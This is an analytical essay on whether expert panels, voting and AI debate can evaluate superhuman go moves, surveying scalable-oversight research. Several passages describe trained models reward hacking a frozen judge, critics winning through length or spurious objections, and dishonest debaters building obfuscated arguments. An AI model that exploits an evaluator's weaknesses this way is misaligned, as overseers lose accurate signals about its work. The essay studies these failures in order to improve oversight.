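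If the search did work, it would be a success for human judgement, because ten moves from an opening position the game is far from over and no win or loss could affect the ratings. Move 37 would be harder to justify this way if Hassabis is right that the stone's value appeared about a hundred moves later, because the professional would have to sense that value long before it was visible.

### What experts can learn to see

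Professionals eventually adopted many of the programs' ideas. Silver says they now study the corner sequences, or *joseki*, that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer over the traditional ones, and play them in top competitions. They could understand the new sequences even though they had not invented them.

Experts in other games had avoided good ideas for reasons that would also mislead an evaluator. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals, partly by using *overbets*, bets much larger than the pot. Its developer Noam Brown, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, explains that strong players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason. A value function fitted to the results of human games would also have undervalued overbets, because most of those in its data would have come from people who used them badly.

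Libratus's opponents received a log of all its hands at the end of each day, including the ones it hadn't shown, and still lost. Many said afterwards that they would overbet more. Seeing overbetting work repeatedly had changed their judgement. Under MONA, the evaluator doesn't see that kind of evidence.

An expert may even approve of a strategy and still refuse to use it. Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert who worked with programs that play the game, saw one of them open by playing Germany as a naval power, which leaves it exposed if France attacks. He told Dharna and colleagues that experienced players, himself included, could probably improve their average results by copying the opening. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. A network that imitated Zijlstra would avoid the full opening, but a program trained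 on his estimates of average results might learn it. Lindner's argument depends on this kind of gap between judgement and play, although Zijlstra formed his judgement after seeing the program's results.

In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether leading chess players could learn ideas directly from AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in its network's internal activity that distinguished the lines its search preferred from those it rejected. They kept patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples, then selected chess positions to illustrate each one.

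Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices and the lines it had calculated, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same patterns. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often at the end than at the beginning. The result suggests that some superhuman ideas are only slightly beyond what experts already see, and that experts can learn to understand them.

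The study was small, with only a handful of positions for each player, so chance and differences in difficulty could account for part of the improvement. Choosing better moves in selected positions also doesn't show that a player will win more games. The filter removed ideas that the weaker network couldn't learn before they reached the grandmasters, and an expert evaluator is least likely to understand those ideas.

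Minkyu Shin and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary professional go, also in 2023. For decades of professional games, they used a superhuman program to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's own choice. The professionals' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves, meaning ones that hadn't appeared in the earlier games, became more common after AlphaGo and more strongly associated with good decisions.

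A comparison of before and after can't prove that the programs caused all of this. Professionals may also have memorised openings from the programs, which would raise their scores without improving their judgement in unfamiliar positions. But the timing and the change in novel moves fit the players' accounts. Before AlphaGo, a professional who played a novel move was more likely to be making a mistake, but afterwards players could use the programs to find out which novel moves were good.

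### Which year's professional?

Lantz reports in *go lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, losing the first and winning the other two. Lantz describes the handicap as roughly equivalent to one extra move at the start. Three games are too few to measure the gap reliably, since a player with only a 20% chance in each game would win at least two of three about 10% of the time. Still, the match suggests that the best human is now close enough to a superhuman program to win with a small head start.

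The limit that a professional evaluator sets on a program's strength rises as professionals learn. A value function fitted to Shin Jinseo's judgement today would therefore probably evaluate positions better than one fitted to Lee Sedol's in March 2016. A program trained on the newer function could learn openings that professionals used to reject, and perhaps fifth-line shoulder hits.

But much of what professionals learned in those ten years came from programs that had played millions of games and learned from who won. When a professional in 2026 approves of an early 3-3 invasion, that approval is based partly on those results. MONA's rules allow this, but in Filan's experiment it would make human judgement look more powerful than it was before the programs arrived. For a task in which no program has yet learned from reliable results, a professional from early 2016 is the better comparison.

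KataGo's human-trained network, which has settings for different years, could help to estimate how much of a modern professional's skill as an evaluator comes from the engines. An experimenter could have it finish games in the style of 2015 and again in the style of 2023, and fit a value function to each set of results. Two otherwise identical programs, each choosing the moves that its own value function rates highest, would then play the same opponents. The difference in their ratings would be only a rough measure, because the network doesn't read ahead, whereas a professional who takes 12 minutes over a move certainly does.

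## A panel of experts, voting or debating

Lindner suggested that a team of experts could argue about a move before rating it. Having them vote is simpler. Each expert independently compares two candidate moves, and training treats the majority's choice as the better one. Whether this beats asking a single expert depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes.

### When a majority is worse than its members

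Suppose that three judges each have a probability p of choosing the better of two moves, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.6 this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. The same reasoning works for larger panels:

| Chance that one judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
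| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 25% |

Condorcet showed in 1785 that if judges vote independently and each is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority less likely to reach the right verdict. This could happen when a good move breaks a rule every judge learned as a child, as AlphaGo's Move 37 did.

An average over many positions can hide this. Suppose professionals choose correctly 70% of the time in ordinary positions, but only 20% of the time in the one position in five where the better move breaks a rule they share. A single professional is right 60% of the time overall, and a panel of 11 is right 74% of the time. But in the rule-breaking positions the panel is right only about 1% of the time. A program trained on the panel's votes would probably be stronger overall than one trained on a single professional's choices, but would learn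 even fewer of the better moves that break the rule.

Votes can also fail to produce a ranking. If one professional ranks three moves A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A greedy policy then has no highest-rated move to choose, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would give all three moves the same score.

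Averaging numerical ratings avoids the cycle and gives a confident minority more influence. Suppose all 11 professionals rate a conventional move at 0.50, while eight of them rate a strange move at 0.47 and the other three rate it at 0.60. The strange move loses the vote 8–3 but has the higher average, 0.505. A program should learn from the average if strong opinions about strange moves are usually well founded, and from the vote if they are usually misplaced enthusiasm.

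### Game programs that vote

Voting has worked well among game programs. In *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi* (2011), Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues had several shogi programs each choose a move and played the one with the most votes. Ito, Obata and colleagues combined three programs, YSS, GPS Shogi and Bonanza, and the combination was stronger than any of them alone. In 2010 Akara, a system that polled four programs this way, beat the leading women's professional Ichiyo Shimizu, though in only one game.

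The voters can all come from the same program. Sato (2013) explains in *An Analysis of Voting Algorithm in Games* that the shogi researchers made many players from Bonanza by adding random noise to its evaluation. This probably helps because some moves look best only under a fragile estimate, and they lose votes when a little noise changes it.

Leandro Marcolino, Albert Jiang and Milind Tambe showed in 2013 that a team of different go programs can outplay a team of copies of its strongest member. A weaker program can help if it is more likely than the strongest one to find the best move in some positions. In follow-up work the next year, the mixed team did better as the board grew, and eventually overtook the team of copies.

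All these voters chose moves by searching, and the winning move had to be one that some program had proposed. In Filan's experiment, the program in training proposes the moves and the experts only rate them, so the panel could approve a move that none of its members would have played. The panel still needs members who make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers are correct. The best of its ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Professionals who studied with the same teachers, or more recently with the same programs, may share just as many.

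### Settling a move by debate

A debate can change the judges' minds by showing them something they had missed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a system each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

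Suppose Black is to move late in a go game and trails by 10 points. One stretch of boundary is unsettled, worth 6 points to whoever plays there first. White has a group of eight stones in a corner, surrounding 4 points of territory. The amateur judge thinks the group is safe, so he would take the boundary and hope for a mistake later. The first debater agrees, but the second wants Black to attack the corner.

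The first debater objects that White can answer the attack by making a second eye, which would keep the group alive permanently. The second responds with a sacrifice that destroys the eye. The first then has White try to capture the black stones that cut the corner off from the rest of the board. The second points out that those black stones now have four liberties (adjacent empty points), while the white group has three, and that it is Black's turn.

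The judge now only has to count. White needs four moves to capture and Black needs three, and Black goes first, so the corner dies. White loses 4 points of territory there. Black gains 12 points of territory and eight prisoners, for a total swing of 24. Even if White then takes the boundary, Black finishes ahead by

−10 + 24 − 6 = 8 points

The amateur had to trust that the first debater had given White's best defence, although he didn't have to find the sacrifice himself. If White had a better defence, the amateur approved an attack that loses the game.

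Debaters can also play the game to its end. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody much weaker than AlphaZero can tell whether its move is good, but a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to the move, and the two can keep playing until a novice can count the score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise treats any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins.

### What an ideal debate could decide

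Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much a weak judge could learn this way. Their judge, H, is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H outputs 1 for "true".

If H answers questions q directly, it can settle only problems in the class P, which are the ones a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If a powerful system supplies a solution x for H to check, H can settle the class NP:

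there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1

With an opponent who may reply y, the question becomes harder:

there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The proof uses the standard result that any PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form. When the answer is "true", the first debater can always make a statement that keeps it true whatever the opponent says, just as a player in a winning position always has a move that keeps the win. Perfect play in go with a limit on the number of turns is a PSPACE problem.

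One of their examples shows why the judge has little to do. Suppose the first debater gives a false count of the prime numbers up to a million. The opponent asks for the count up to half a million. At least one half of the range must now have a false count, and the opponent says which. They repeat this on that half, and after about 20 halvings the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows more generally that, for any problem such a debate can decide, the number of queries needed from the judge grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

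The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, with no limit on their computing power, and that the judge never gets the last question wrong. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and say that whether debate works with people has to be tested. They tested it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits that saw only a few pixels of each image. When two debaters chose six pixels to reveal, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

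The assumption about optimal play matters a great deal in go. One line of play settles which side wins if both players are perfect, but if they are strong and imperfect, it is only one game. If two moves win 51% and 50% of the time, it would take about 5,000 games from each position to reduce the typical error in the difference to one percentage point. The judge would therefore learn almost nothing about which move is better from a debate over them, even if both debaters were much stronger than he is.

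### Arguments too tangled to judge

The halving trick works because the opponent knows which half is false. If he knows only that the total is wrong and guesses at each halving, he will reach the false entry about once in a million debates. Otherwise, the judge will see him challenge something true.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, so the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to show where the argument goes wrong.

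Theorists have since tried to design debates that avoid the problem. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version in which an honest debater needs only polynomial computing power, even if the dishonest one has exponentially more. In a 2025 version called prover-estimator debate, one side divides a claim into parts and the other assigns a probability to each. The honest side no longer has to pinpoint the flaw, but the guarantee holds only if small errors in those probabilities don't change the conclusion.

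A local fight in go rarely has this problem, because the debaters can play it out and see who gets captured, but a claim about the whole board often does. "Black's wall is worth 20 points" may depend on a dozen fights that haven't started, and a debater who thinks the figure should be 15 can't identify which of them will go worse for Black than the estimate assumes. If Move 37 helped about a hundred moves later, as Hassabis says, its defender would have had to make this kind of claim.

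### A chess player with lying advisers

A small experiment on the forum LessWrong tested whether a weak chess player can use advice from stronger players when some of them are lying. *Deception Chess* describes the first game. The player had one honest adviser and two who wanted him to lose, and he didn't know which one was honest. The group's ratings ranged very roughly from 800–900 to 1500–1600. The opponent was a chess program that the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300.

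The player won, although at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers. He said the advisers suggested many moves that he recognised as good but wouldn't have considered, and that comparing moves was much easier than coming up with them, which is Lindner's claim about evaluation.

But the liars had mostly given good advice to gain his trust before betraying him, and one of them never did betray him. At move 21 the honest adviser recommended a queen move. One liar made up a concern that the queen might get trapped, and the player chose a safer move. Computer analysis afterwards showed that the concern was justified, so the lie may have saved the game. Later the player rejected a good sacrifice from the honest adviser because it looked suspicious. Such distrust would also make a judge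 less likely to accept a strange but excellent go move.

In the second game, a newcomer to chess had advisers rated around 1900. He was sure that one of them was lying, but when short of time he followed that adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, which the honest adviser called a horrible blunder. He lost his queen and the game. He had also struggled with chess notation. The honest adviser found it hard to justify the moves he recommended, because the player couldn't follow a line for more than a move or two and the discussion fell back on general principles.

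The organiser never ran a third game. Two games can't show how often advice of this kind works, but they suggest how it fails. A judge who can't follow the moves has to rely on general principles, and may reject a good move because it violates them.

### How far apart can the judge and the debaters be?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how a gap in ability between language models affects oversight. They had models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, and fitted Elo ratings to the results. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability, allowing for chains in which each trusted model helps oversee a slightly stronger one. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other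 three games.

Debate leads mostly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, as Engels and colleagues point out. More encouragingly, in their main debate test, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, so 400 points there can't be converted into go grades.

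### Human judges and persuasive debaters

The best recent evidence on human judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about their topic. People who then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single adviser, who might be arguing for either answer, did not improve.

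Voting gave the highest scores. After the debate, group decisions were right 62.5% of the time, and weighting votes by the judges' confidence raised that to 65.3%. Individual judges from much the same pool were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so voting added only a point or two and the weighting a few more. Three independent judges with that accuracy would have reached about 67%.

Carro and colleagues also let small groups discuss the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. This is relevant to Lindner's suggestion, because a team of experts talking over a move is closer to such a discussion than to two debaters who each want to win. Panels of identical language models did worse. In these panels, minority judges with the right answer gave it up more often than minority judges with the wrong answer corrected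 it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. For an expert panel in go, collecting the votes before anyone speaks would probably be safer.

Skilled persuasion can also undo some of the benefit of debate. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or early framing, without changing the facts of the story. Among 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to establish which technique caused the shift. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, though a debater trained for months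 against one judge could have more.

Go debaters could avoid most rhetoric by communicating only in moves, but an amateur judge would then lose helpful advice such as "count the liberties here". *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a compromise in which the systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. In the corner example, the debaters could agree that everything depends on the capturing race and show the amateur only that race.

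### Training against a weaker judge

Most of these experiments test whether a debate helps the judge on a single occasion. In Filan's experiment, however, the program would train on the judge's verdicts for a long time and could learn the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studied this problem with mathematics questions. The judge was a small, frozen language model. A larger model learned to write solutions that the judge accepted, and in the debate version it also learned to write critiques of those solutions.

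Without critiques, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, the same over-optimization that Gao and colleagues had measured. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with critiques and stayed near that level much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critiques made up about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the truth. The debate version also trained more slowly, because it had a lower learning rate and used only half of each batch for solutions, which may explain part of the delay in over-optimization.

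The judge alone solved only 66.7% of these problems. Both versions of the trained model scored higher at their peak, so a policy trained on a frozen evaluator's verdicts can become better than the evaluator at the task. The comparison with go is imperfect because the larger model already had abilities that training could draw out, and a written solution is easier to check than an opening move.

In early debate runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably teaches debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They also describe similar work by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

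A critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of language models on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. It had no effect in the other two. With only five pairs tested, this rule is plausible but not established.

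Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers, cutting these errors by 7 to 10 percentage points. It hardly affected how often the judge rejected right answers. A go evaluator needs this kind of help most, since overrated bad moves do the most harm. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. A go experimenter could therefore begin with a program that shows the amateur the best refutation it can find for each move. A program starting from random play would be a useless critic at first, so the experimenter would need to start with one that imitates the amateur or wait until the program had improved.

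### Debate or look-ahead for the go evaluator

A rough calculation supports Filan's doubts about running debates. If each of two debaters speaks three times, using up to 100 words each time, as in the study by Carro and colleagues, the judge reads up to 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes. Finding the best of 250 moves through a knockout tournament takes 249 debates, or about ten hours per turn. A shortlist of ten moves reduces this to about 22 minutes per turn, or about 36 hours for a game with 100 turns. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human verdicts, but the program could then exploit that model's errors.

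Filan's alternative, look-ahead, is a good substitute for debate in go, because a debate about go is close to a minimax search. But two strong debaters use their skill to choose one important line to show the amateur, while a search may have to rate thousands of positions to find it.

With either method, the approval depends more on the game's real result as the lines of play get longer. Irving and colleagues say that AlphaZero can be viewed as a debate with the rules of go as the judge instead of a human. A program trained on debates that always reached the end of the game should also become superhuman, but the amateur judge would only have counted the score.

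Longer lines carry little safety risk in go, where the rules are exact and winning is the only goal. Elsewhere they weaken MONA's protection, because an overseer may approve a business plan for its forecast profit without realizing that the profit comes from something she would have forbidden.

Lindner told Filan that forecasting still has an advantage over waiting for the result. An overseer who sees in a simulation that a chemical will cloud her judgement can be suspicious of it, whereas one who has already taken it will approve. Filan replied that an overseer who distrusts every unusual plan with a good forecast will also reject some excellent ones.

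A debate might help with this difficulty, because the opposing debater wins by explaining where the profit would come from. This works only if the opponent can find the explanation and the overseer isn't swayed by the better speaker. In go, the debaters can play out the refutation on the board and let the overseer count the points.
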